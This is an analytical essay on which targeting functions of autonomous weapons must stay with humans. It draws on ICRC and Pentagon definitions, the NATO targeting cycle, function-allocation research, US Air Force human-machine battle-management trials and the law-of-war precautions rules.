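# Which functions of an autonomous weapon must be reserved for humans

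## Weapon functions and three meanings of "only a human can"

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means using force against it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Phalanx guns have defended American warships against missiles since 1980, and Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, has searched for enemy radars to attack since the early 1990s. Newer designs use machine learning to recognise targets in more changeable surroundings. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

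Every autonomous weapon combines many functions, which are separate tasks within an attack, such as finding an object, working out what it is and releasing the munition. Some may be human-only functions, which a person must perform no matter what machines are available. The rest are human-or-machine functions, which either may acceptably perform. Sorting them requires a definition of the weapon, a list of its functions and some care with the phrase "only a human can", which people use for three different claims.

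### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon are similar. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper updated in 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. "Without human intervention" means that after a person switches the weapon on, information from its sensors triggers the force, based on a target profile. This is a stored, general description, such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person therefore does not know in advance exactly which object the weapon will strike, or when or where.

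The United States uses nearly the same words in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs American development and use of these weapons. Under the directive, a weapon remains autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it; the department calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may track and identify possible targets on its own, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

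The definitions differ on mines. The ICRC counts a mine as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon, whereas the American directive excludes mines. Many of the delegations in Geneva also exclude them, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a study by a professor of international law at the University of Exeter. Sari says a mine typically doesn't choose among candidates but reacts to whatever touches or approaches it. Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon therefore depends on what "selecting" involves, a problem that extends well beyond mines.

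The ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" in 2014. For a meeting that March with representatives of 21 states and 13 independent experts, it defined autonomous weapons by their autonomy in "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets". Modern weapons also automate navigation, flight control, communications and self-diagnosis. Hardly anyone objects to a drone that lands itself, so the definition had to pick out the automation that raises legal and moral concerns.

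In 2011 the ICRC distinguished "automated" weapons, which detect a particular type of object and then fire, from "autonomous" ones, which learn or adapt as circumstances change. The background paper in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the full report of the expert meeting, found this boundary unclear because weapons on both sides of it select and attack targets independently, within limits that people have programmed, and seem to differ only in how much freedom they have. *Autonomous weapons* (2014), the ICRC's statement to governments in Geneva that May, identified the central issue as the possible absence of human control over the critical functions, and therefore over the use of force. It added that weapons built with existing technology could raise the same concerns as future ones.

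Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) take the emphasis on functions further in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*. They argue that regulators should examine capabilities rather than treat autonomous weapons as a class, because designers can add autonomous capabilities to virtually any weapon. Letting a robot plan its own path is generally uncontroversial, but using facial recognition to pick out people as potential targets is deeply controversial on any system.

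Another set of terms describes a person's role in the "loop", the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine stops at certain points and continues only after a person's input. With a human on the loop, the machine continues by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. These labels work well enough for one function at a time, but Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), objects that a single label cannot describe a weapon whose functions involve people differently. For example, a drone that takes off and lands by itself but waits for a person before attacking has a human out of the loop for takeoff and landing and in the loop for attacks.

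### An attack from start to finish

NATO's doctrine, which Sari describes in detail, shows how much work precedes a shot. NATO uses deliberate targeting for targets that planners know about in advance, and a faster procedure, dynamic targeting, for those found too late to include in the plan.

The deliberate cycle has six phases, which an enemy fuel depot can illustrate. First, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body, decides which sets of targets the alliance may consider, and the commander gives guidance on what the operation should achieve. Intelligence staff then search for objects of interest and find the depot. They determine its location, describe it, work out what it does, judge how much it matters to the enemy, and add it to a list of candidates. Staff also check whether the intelligence is accurate, current and from credible sources. In a formal review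 called validation, they consider whether the depot is a lawful military objective and whether the operation's own rules on force permit an attack. Some objects go on a no-strike list instead.

Staff then rank the depot alongside other validated targets and consider which weapon would suit each. They also assess proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The commander approves a final ranked list and passes it to the units that will attack. Just before firing, the crew must still obtain "positive identification", which means reasonable certainty that the thing in front of them is the target on the list.

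A rocket launcher that appears on a road during the operation goes through the short version of the process, which has seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Crews locate the launcher and keep track of it. At the "target" step, a commander with the necessary authority approves an attack on that particular launcher, using criteria settled earlier. After the unit attacks, staff exploit whatever the strike yielded, such as new intelligence, and assess the damage. People apply much the same criteria as they would to the depot, but faster and less formally. In close combat, the person shooting may make the whole decision.

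Without NATO's vocabulary, the work comes to about fourteen functions. The order varies in practice, and some of them recur.

| Function | In the case of the launcher |
|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Stop rocket fire on a town; permit attacks on launchers |
| Detecting an object | Notice a large vehicle on the road |
| Locating and tracking it | Establish its position and follow it |
| Matching it to a description | Conclude that it is a launcher and not a lorry |
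| Checking the information | Find out how old the image is and whether another source agrees |
| Judging its legal status | Decide whether it is a military objective |
| Ranking it | Put it ahead of a supply truck |
| Choosing the means | Pick a munition, an aim point and a moment |
| Weighing civilian harm | Compare the danger to nearby houses with the military gain |
| Approving the attack | Commit to striking this vehicle |
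| Confirming the target | Check, just before firing, that it is still the same vehicle |
| Releasing force | Fire |
| Watching and stopping | Call off the attack if a bus pulls alongside |
| Assessing damage | Establish what the strike destroyed |

Machines already do some of this work outside any weapon. The American Project Maven programme detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. These are decision-support systems, which produce advice that requires at least one human decision before any force is used. Sari finds that software is used at every stage of the cycle, but that no existing system runs the whole cycle.

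An autonomous weapon is usually used near the end of the targeting process. Before a Harpy flies, people choose the area it will search and supply a library of hostile radar signatures. In the air, the weapon looks for radar emissions, compares each with the library and attacks one that matches, without anyone reviewing that particular radar. The match replaces both validation and approval, which NATO's staff would have carried out as separate steps for the depot.

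### How finely to divide the attack

"Selecting a target" covers several functions that different performers can carry out. When a Harpy attacks, people have already decided that hostile radars are the targets, and the weapon selects the particular radar. It is therefore correct to say either that people selected the target or that the weapon did.

Someone first chooses a category of target, such as rocket launchers. Someone then writes the target profile, which describes the category by features a sensor can measure: a certain length, a certain heat pattern, a tube at a certain angle. Someone also sets a confidence threshold, the degree of resemblance at which the weapon will treat an object as a launcher. Once active, the weapon compares the objects it senses with the profile. If several meet the threshold, it may also have to rank them.

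The threshold is the easiest of these to overlook. In an invented example, an area contains 10 launchers and 1,000 lorries, and the weapon's software scores each vehicle for its resemblance to a launcher. At a strict threshold it accepts 7 launchers and 1 lorry. At a looser one it accepts 9 launchers and 20 lorries. The looser setting catches two more launchers but exposes nineteen more lorries to attack, and the share of accepted vehicles that are launchers falls from about 88 to 31 per cent. Any imperfect recogniser involves a trade-off of this sort, and no fact about image processing settles how many more lorries should be put at risk to catch another launcher. An engineer may have settled it months earlier without thinking of it as a decision about whom to attack.

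Sari calls such acts second-order because they are choices about how identification and selection will later operate. Since people make these choices before activation, he concludes that selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. That description is sound, but it doesn't satisfy anyone who wants a person to choose each target. A rule that "a human must select the target" permits the Harpy if choosing the category of target is enough, but forbids it if a person must choose the individual radar.

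American policy takes the narrower view. For the U.S. Department of Defense, target selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group. This definition still leaves hard cases. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that a person selected. The word "identify" is also ambiguous. Sari counts at least five senses of it in the Geneva talks, from mere detection to legal classification, which helps to explain the long dispute there over the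 formula "identify, select and engage".

Functions can also be divided too finely. If matching is broken into comparisons of one pixel with another, no single step looks like a judgment, even though the whole sequence ends in a strike on a vehicle. A list of parts can also hide how they affect one another. Conn and colleagues warn that an error in one component may cause errors elsewhere, which makes the cause hard to trace. It is sensible to split a function only where its parts could have different performers or call for different kinds of judgment. By that standard, setting the threshold and matching against it are separate functions, but the thousands of calculations within matching are not.

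### Three meanings of "only a human can"

The claim that only a human can perform one of these functions, such as weighing civilian harm, can mean three things. It may mean that machines do not yet perform the function well enough, which is a claim about capability. It may mean that a law or policy forbids machines to perform it. Or it may be a constitutive claim, which is a claim about what makes an act the act it is. In that case, nothing a machine does counts as weighing civilian harm.

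The familiar examples of constitutive claims concern promises and verdicts. A parrot that repeats "I promise" has not made a promise at all. Even if software predicted every jury's verdict correctly, its outputs would still be forecasts, because a verdict is by definition the jury's own decision.

One can tell the claims apart by imagining that someone assigns the function to a machine anyway. If the claim is about capability, the machine does the job badly. If it is a prohibition, the machine may do the job very well, but whoever assigned it has broken a rule. If it is constitutive, the job remains undone, however good the output looks.

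The distinction between these claims matters because better AI would affect them differently. It could refute capability claims. At the 2014 expert meeting, the ICRC recorded the view that software could not make the qualitative judgments that the rules of war require, and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. Sari, writing in 2026, still regards the credibility of intelligence as hard for software to judge, and names limited on-board computing power as a reason why no deployed weapon runs the entire targeting cycle. Each of these claims is about the machines of its time. Good enough test results would overturn it, and anyone who had no other reason for reserving the function for humans would then have to give up that position.

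A prohibition stays in force until someone with authority changes it, even if machines improve. British policy in 2014, for example, ruled out the "autonomous release of weapons", however accurate the weapon. Better AI can weaken the case for a prohibition adopted because machines made too many mistakes, but not for one adopted for other reasons, such as keeping a person accountable. Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop, but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that no such requirement exists. The Pentagon's directive has a looser requirement, for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

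Better performance cannot make a constitutive claim false, though a change in the institution could. A legislature might enact that a program's output counts as a verdict, but it could do so whether the program was good or bad. Constitutive claims are weak because they fit few weapon functions. Releasing force is a physical event, and a missile destroys a launcher whoever or whatever fired it. Detecting, tracking and guiding likewise don't depend on who or what performs them. The claim has some plausibility only for functions such as approving an attack or judging its lawfulness, where it may matter that a person has made a commitment and can answer for it.

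Statements about autonomous weapons often fit more than one of these meanings. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this determination to machine processes. As an interpretation of the law, this is a prohibition, which fits the ICRC's emphasis on human accountability. It could also be the constitutive claim that a program's output of "lawful" is not a legal determination, however often it agrees with a good lawyer. Some participants at the 2014 meeting held that the decision to take someone's life must remain with humans, out of respect for human dignity. This could be a prohibition, which assumes that machines can make such a decision. It could also mean that a machine that fires has not decided anything, so giving it this function would lead to deaths that nobody decided on. A critic who cites error rates against either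 version has mistaken it for a claim about capability.

### Reserved by design or left to choice

If a function ought to be human-only, how the weapon is built matters as much as the rule in determining whether a person performs it in practice.

A hypothetical gun that guards the road into a military base comes in two versions. Both have the same camera, recognition software and barrel. In the locked version, the firing mechanism works only after a person has examined the particular target and pressed a button. The switchable version has the same button and an "automatic" switch. When the switch is on, the gun fires at whatever matches its target profile. The base commander has ordered the crew to keep the switch off.

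On an ordinary night both guns work the same way, because a person approves every shot. They differ when the operator falls asleep, the cable to the control room fails, or forty vehicles come down the road at once. The locked gun does not fire, but the crew of the switchable gun can set it to fire without approval, and their commander can order them to. Approval is reserved by design in the locked gun, meaning that the weapon cannot proceed unless a person performs the function. In the switchable gun, approval by a person is an operational choice that lasts only as long as the order requiring it.

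Something close to the switchable gun exists. The Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun with a machine gun and a grenade launcher, apparently has two modes, according to the background paper in the ICRC's 2014 report. In one, it identifies a target and signals a remote operator, who authorises the attack, and in the other it selects and attacks targets by itself. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril are harder to classify. Just Security describes a drone that can carry out an entire mission alone but whose operator must make the final decision to engage, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The article attributes this restraint to "system design and standard operating procedure", so a buyer or treaty inspector could not tell from it whether the drone could still attack by itself if someone rewrote the procedure.

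American policy takes some account of the difference. Under the directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from that review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The test depends on intention, however, and a weapon may be physically able to function autonomously before anyone intends it to.

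A function can be reserved by design without being human-only. The maker of the locked gun may have left out the automatic mode to save money, and another maker could add it without doing anything wrong. Conversely, if approving each shot is a human-only function, the switchable gun's design does not reserve it, even on the nights when the crew obeys the order.

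## Assigning functions by comparing human and machine performance

Claims about capability are the easiest to test, because one can measure how well people and machines perform the same task. Engineers have long made such comparisons when deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines, a practice called function allocation. They developed their methods largely for air traffic control and nuclear power plants, but the same reasoning applies to weapons.

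### Lists, plots and levels

The best-known comparison appeared in a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. He and nine co-authors compared people and machines in eleven statements. They judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, keeping large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at reacting quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

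If the list were taken literally, a machine would guide the munition towards a rocket launcher and a person would tell the launcher from a lorry, because the list assigns pattern recognition to people. But software now tells vehicles apart too, and it learns to do so by generalising from examples, which no machine could do in 1951. Fitts's group had warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. Even an updated list would rank people against machines without establishing whether either is good enough for the job.

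*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) replaced the list with a sequence of decisions. For each function, a designer first asks whether it must be automated, using checklists of conditions that people cannot tolerate, such as radiation and extreme heat, and of human limits such as reaction time. The designer then asks whether automation is technically feasible, whether a human must perform the function, and whether a person could do the work.

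The designer considers whether a human or a machine is preferable only after answering these questions. The method plots human performance on one axis and machine performance on the other. If one does a function far better than the other, the function goes to the better performer. If both do it well, the designer can use other criteria, such as cost, to choose. If neither does it well, the designer has to divide the work differently and try again. Price restated the approach for engineering in general in 1985.

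Whether a human must perform a function is a separate question from whether a machine could perform it. A designer may therefore assign a function to a person without comparing human and machine performance, for example because a regulation requires it. The plot applies only to the functions that remain after the mandatory assignments.

Weapons designers seem to have made little use of such methods at the time. Regulations for American military procurements required function allocation as a step in the design cycle, but the company where Pulliam and Price worked searched the histories of recent procurements and found no case in which anyone had allocated functions systematically across a whole system.

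Many functions are neither fully human nor fully automatic. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, three specialists in how people work with machines, divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For choosing an action, they described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out, and at level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person.

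On this scale, a sentry gun that cannot fire until someone approves each target is at level 5. A gun that fires unless its supervisor objects within a few seconds is at level 6, even if its camera and software are identical. Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to consider first how a proposed level would affect the person's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the automation was and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

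### A minimum standard

These methods suggest a test for assigning one function in one setting. Let *h* be how well a person performs the function, *m* how well the machine does, and *t* the minimum acceptable performance. The function is human-only if *h* ≥ *t* and *m* < *t*, and human-or-machine if both *h* and *m* are at least *t*. If *h* < *t*, either only the machine meets the minimum or neither does.

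| | Machine meets the minimum (*m* ≥ *t*) | Machine falls short (*m* < *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| Person meets the minimum (*h* ≥ *t*) | Human-or-machine | Human-only |
| Person falls short (*h* < *t*) | Machine-only | Neither should perform it |

A function's class depends on the setting. In an invented example, the function is to confirm, just before firing, that a vehicle is a rocket launcher. Performance is the share of vehicles classified correctly in the time available, and the minimum is 0.95.

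| Setting | *h* | *m* | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert on a clear day | 0.98 | 0.97 | Human-or-machine |
| Town full of lorries and decoys | 0.96 | 0.82 | Human-only |
| Same town, with two seconds to decide | 0.70 | 0.82 | Neither |
| Same town, with ample time and software five years newer | 0.96 | 0.96 | Human-or-machine |

In the hurried case the machine performs much better than the person, but neither is good enough to confirm the target, so the commander must find more time, use some other means of identification or hold fire. Being better than a human is a different standard from being good enough, and in the desert the machine meets only the second. It makes errors on 3 per cent of vehicles, compared with 2 per cent for the person. The test permits either, although someone who wanted as few errors as possible would still choose the person.

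Like the confidence threshold, *t* has to be chosen and can't be determined by measurement, and it should be stricter where more civilians are nearby. A single figure also combines two different errors, missing a launcher and striking a lorry, so a recogniser could reach 0.95 in an area with few launchers by calling every vehicle a lorry. A more careful version would set a minimum standard for each kind of error and require a performer to meet both.

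### Uncertainty and certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has a theory of why the setting matters so much. She extends the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's scheme, dividing tasks by the kind of thinking they demand. Skill-based tasks are practised responses that need little thought, such as keeping an aircraft level. Rule-based tasks follow a procedure, such as the steps for an engine fire. Knowledge-based tasks have no procedure that fits, so a person must reason from an understanding of how things work. Expertise-based tasks require judgment that comes from long experience, and people need this judgment most when they are least certain about what is happening. Machines are strongest at skill-based tasks, provided their sensors work well, and at rule-based tasks when the rules cover the case, but people's advantage grows with uncertainty.

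Cummings applied the idea to weapons in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), using two American mistakes as examples. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates. In 1994 two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

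The embassy was a fixed building that planners had ample time to study. Cummings argued that a Tomahawk cruise missile was already more accurate against such targets than a pilot under stress. The helicopters were moving, and the pilots had little time to identify them. She held that people should keep identifying targets in such cases, because image recognition in 2019 was brittle. One algorithm recognised a school bus and a fire engine in ordinary positions but misidentified them in unusual ones, such as lying on their sides. But Cummings thought it premature to assume that machines would never cope with uncertainty in battle.

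The embassy case also shows why humans and machines must be compared on the right function. A missile would also have hit the embassy, because it would have used the same coordinates as the aircraft. Guidance worked, but the check of the target information failed. Cummings similarly argues that the most meaningful human control is deciding in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions, whereas a pilot watching the last seconds of a bomb's flight has too little time and too much else to do.

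Cummings therefore proposed certification in place of constant control. A senior person would certify that the target is legitimate and state under what conditions. Separately, developers would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies targets, responds to unexpected events and follows the rules of engagement significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. They would also have to protect it against cyberattack. She argued that armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that met that standard.

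Her standard is *m* > *h* with a margin, so it has the weakness shown in the crowded town example. Where people perform very badly, a machine could qualify while making an intolerable number of mistakes. A certifier could avoid this by also requiring *m* ≥ *t*.

Proving either is hard. If the tolerable rate is one misidentified vehicle in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower. The trials must also resemble the battle in which the weapon will be used, including an enemy who tries to deceive it. In her Technology and Society article, Cummings conceded that engineers did not know how to predict when a vision algorithm would misidentify something. Until someone shows that a machine meets the minimum, a cautious regulator has to assume that it does not.

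### When automating one task changes another

The test treats *h* as a fixed property of people, an assumption that critics of function allocation have attacked for decades. In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan pointed out a paradox in comparing people with machines. The comparison requires a description of the person's work in a machine's terms, but if that description is exact, engineers can eventually build a machine that follows it, and the person has no job left. Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary rather than comparable, and that designers should ask how each can make up for what the other lacks.

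Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, went further in 2002 and rejected the idea that a designer can hand one task to a machine and leave everything else unchanged. The machine creates new work, such as setting it up, interpreting its output and noticing when it fails. It can also take away the activity through which people kept track of the situation. In their view, people do not have fixed strengths that a designer can look up in a table.

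Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, uses driving to illustrate what a list of tasks can leave out. Drivers coordinate with other road users. For example, a driver works out whether an approaching cyclist has seen the car, and may wave the cyclist through despite having the right of way. A designer who thinks of driving as perceiving objects and reacting to them misses this coordination, so replacing the driver with sensors looks straightforward. Schraagen notes that military targeting also depends on coordination, sometimes among hundreds of people over months.

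He also describes what the engineer Mica Endsley called the automation conundrum: the better the automation, the less able people are to take over when it fails. Suppose that a base requires at least 95 per cent of doubtful vehicles to be identified correctly, and that a guard who follows vehicles all night achieves 96 per cent. The base then buys software that handles the easy vehicles and wakes the guard for the doubtful ones. Without the earlier hours of observation, the guard identifies only 88 per cent of them correctly, and the software would manage only 80. Identifying doubtful vehicles was a human-only function before the purchase, but now neither the guard nor the software can perform it acceptably.

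The objection is sound, but engineers who accept it still have to decide what to build. Coactive design, which the roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed, is one way to do this. The designer lists the capacities that each task requires, then considers several arrangements in which either a person or a machine leads and the other assists. For each capacity, the designer records whether the leader can manage alone, can manage but not reliably, needs help or cannot do it at all, and whether the assistant could help. Wherever one depends on the other, the designer must make sure that each can see what the other is doing, anticipate what it will do next and influence it. For the guard, this might mean a running display of the vehicles that the software has already dismissed, so that a doubtful one does not come as a surprise.

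Canellas and Haga (2016) applied requirements from the research on function allocation to autonomous weapons. They argued that a weapon needs enough human control for every person and machine on the team to perform its own tasks, with a reasonable amount of work, as the surroundings change. A rule that one operator must approve every shot would fail this requirement if the operator had to review forty vehicles at once.

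They also warned against "leftover" allocation, in which designers automate everything they can and assume people will do the rest. The remaining work is often monitoring, which people do badly, and it comes in bursts, with long idle periods between emergencies. They also listed the problems of people trusting the machine too much or too little, and of people having to answer for the results of tasks they do not perform.

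Careless use of the test produces this leftover allocation because it reserves for humans whatever machines cannot yet do. The remedy is to measure *h* and *m* in the complete system, after the other functions have been assigned, and to repeat the measurement whenever those assignments change. This makes testing more expensive, but it answers the objection.

### Trials of battle management

The US Air Force has run such comparisons since 2025 in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which take place near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and usually last two weeks. Software developers work alongside battle managers, the officers and airmen who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. In the first sprint, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers fought a simulated scenario with their existing tools to set a baseline, then fought a similar one with prototypes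 built during the sprint. Any improvement in the second run may come partly from practice.

DASH 2, a U.S. Air Force experiment in the summer of 2025, compared how people and software chose a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and a military team built the software. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than people working alone, and was about as accurate as they were.

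Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that ran the sprint, was more guarded in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the people took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the algorithm's options would not have worked. For example, it could propose a weapon with an infrared sensor when clouds would block the sensor's view. Claude thought a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

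DASH 2 compared people working alone with people working with software, so it did not measure *m* by itself. If the software proposes an infrared weapon on a cloudy day and the crew discards it, the joint result can be good even though the software failed. The trial supports giving crews such a tool, but it cannot show that the tool could choose weapons without them.

The results of DASH 3, held that autumn, were much more lopsided. Participants from the United States, Canada and Britain had to devise courses of action, which are step-by-step plans for operations such as an airstrike, with its routes, refuelling and supporting jammers. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports that the software needed less than a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes,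 and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

If the minimum were 90 per cent, this would be a machine-only function in that setting. But the setting was unusual, as Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled navy ship. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data and had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all that material so its software could read it.

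The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people as a group. A fair estimate of *h* for a real headquarters would come from experienced staff with familiar data, and it would probably be well above 48 per cent. The result still matters, because tired people also face unfamiliar problems in real wars. But it applies only to those conditions and to one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to develop an executable plan. It doesn't show whether the software could tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

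Later trials have combined several functions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that in May 2026 tools from different companies identified and categorised objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and proposed courses of action. One battle manager said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. Ohlund said early trends resembled those of the previous trials, but the analysis was still under way and he gave no error rates.

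Error rates matter more when functions form a chain. If each of three tools is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right in only about 86 per cent of cases. A chain can thus fall below a minimum accuracy that each tool meets. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers of another sprint in July 2026 changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running. This is a useful test of whether software stops recommending attacks that the rules no longer allow, though Henley reports no scores.

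### Comparisons with soldiers

Battle managers sit in a control room, but the alternative to many autonomous weapons is a frightened soldier with a rifle or a tank gunner with a few seconds to decide. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller complained that both sides of the legal debate claimed to care whether machines would follow the laws of war better than soldiers, yet nobody had compared the two systematically. They proposed breaking each legal principle into the mental tasks it requires, measuring how well machines and soldiers perform those tasks now, estimating how each might improve, and identifying the situations in which one would outperform the other.

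In one of their examples, a real incident, American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group cutting grass in an area where there had been earlier attacks. To avoid an unlawful attack, a soldier or a machine would have had to recognise civilian clothing, see that nobody wore a fighter's insignia, understand that the people were cutting grass and not digging positions, and tell sickles from rifles. The soldiers mistook the group for armed men because the women had removed their headscarves to carry the grass and because the sickles looked like guns. They killed one and injured four, all between six and seventeen years old.

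Trabucco and Heller give reasons to expect more such errors. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear all impair judgment. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy tend to see enemy vehicles. In one experiment, people who held a gun were more likely to perceive a gun in someone else's hand. A machine doesn't tire or fear for its life, so Trabucco and Heller think it could eventually do better in at least some situations.

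Their figures for soldiers do not give a value of *h*. In the 1991 Gulf War, American fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost, or 77 per cent. The error rate also depends on how many vehicles gunners looked at and correctly spared, which this figure does not include. Even with careful gunners, the share would be high if the enemy destroyed very few American vehicles.

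The claim that machines would be free of the soldiers' expectations also needs qualification, because software trained mostly on pictures of enemy vehicles may lean towards the answer "enemy". Success in one setting does not guarantee success in another. Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that identified the weapons of people passing through a doorway with nearly 95 per cent accuracy, but people pass through a doorway one at a time and at close range, which makes them easier to check than field workers half hidden by grass.

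They do suggest working around a machine's weaknesses by letting it attack only categories of object that are targetable beyond doubt. In terms of the test, this changes the setting until *m* reaches *t*. A weapon that cannot tell a farmer from a fighter might still be acceptable against warships on the open sea.

### Whether performance could reserve a function for good

If people meet the minimum standard for confirming targets in a crowded town in a well-designed trial, and every available machine falls short, that is a good reason to reserve the function for people in that setting. But to justify reserving it permanently, one would have to show that no future machine could meet the standard, and trials of existing machines cannot show this.

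Proof that a physical limit prevents machines from performing a function might justify reserving it for humans, but such limits usually apply to people as well. If smoke hides a vehicle completely, neither a gunner nor a camera can identify it. Sometimes a person does better because of extra knowledge, such as a warning from villagers that a wedding party will use the road, but engineers can then try to give the machine the same information. Jordan's paradox similarly holds that the more exactly testers define a good result, the closer they come to specifying a machine that could produce it.

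Good performance is hard to define for some functions. People disagree about how much danger to nearby houses the destruction of one launcher can justify, so testers have no agreed answers against which to score anyone. They can measure neither *h* nor *m*, so the test gives no result and does not assign the function to people. One could instead define good performance as a decision for which a person takes responsibility. Every machine would then fail by definition, however accurate it was. The resulting claim would be a prohibition or a constitutive claim, and it would need a legal or moral argument to support it.

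A performance test can therefore make a function human-only for a particular weapon, setting and period, but never permanently. The period may be long, because it is hard to show that a machine is reliable in war. A regulator who relies on the test should record the minimum performance required, the trial conditions and the software version, and should repeat the trial when any of them changes. A function's classification can change in either direction. If an enemy learns to disguise lorries as launchers in a way that fools the software but not a human observer, a function the machine was performing acceptably becomes human-only again.

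## Whether the law of war reserves judgments for people

Trial results can justify reserving a function for people only until machines improve, but a law could reserve it however good machines become. The relevant law is international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, and the argument is largely about Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Lawyers disagree about whether these words only identify the people who must answer for an attack, or also require those people to make certain judgments themselves.

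### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, but a hotel does so only while troops are using it. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

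Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, protects civilians and their property even when the target is lawful. Before they attack, forces must weigh the harm they expect against a "concrete and direct" military advantage. An attack does not become unlawful merely because it kills civilians whose presence nobody could have foreseen.

Precautions are the steps attackers must take to respect the other two rules. Under Article 57, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and they must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit and, if several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practically possible,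 given both humanitarian and military considerations, so attackers who do everything feasible meet the duty even if they fail. According to Sari, the drafters rejected wording that would have required attackers to "ensure" they had identified targets correctly, because they thought it unrealistic.

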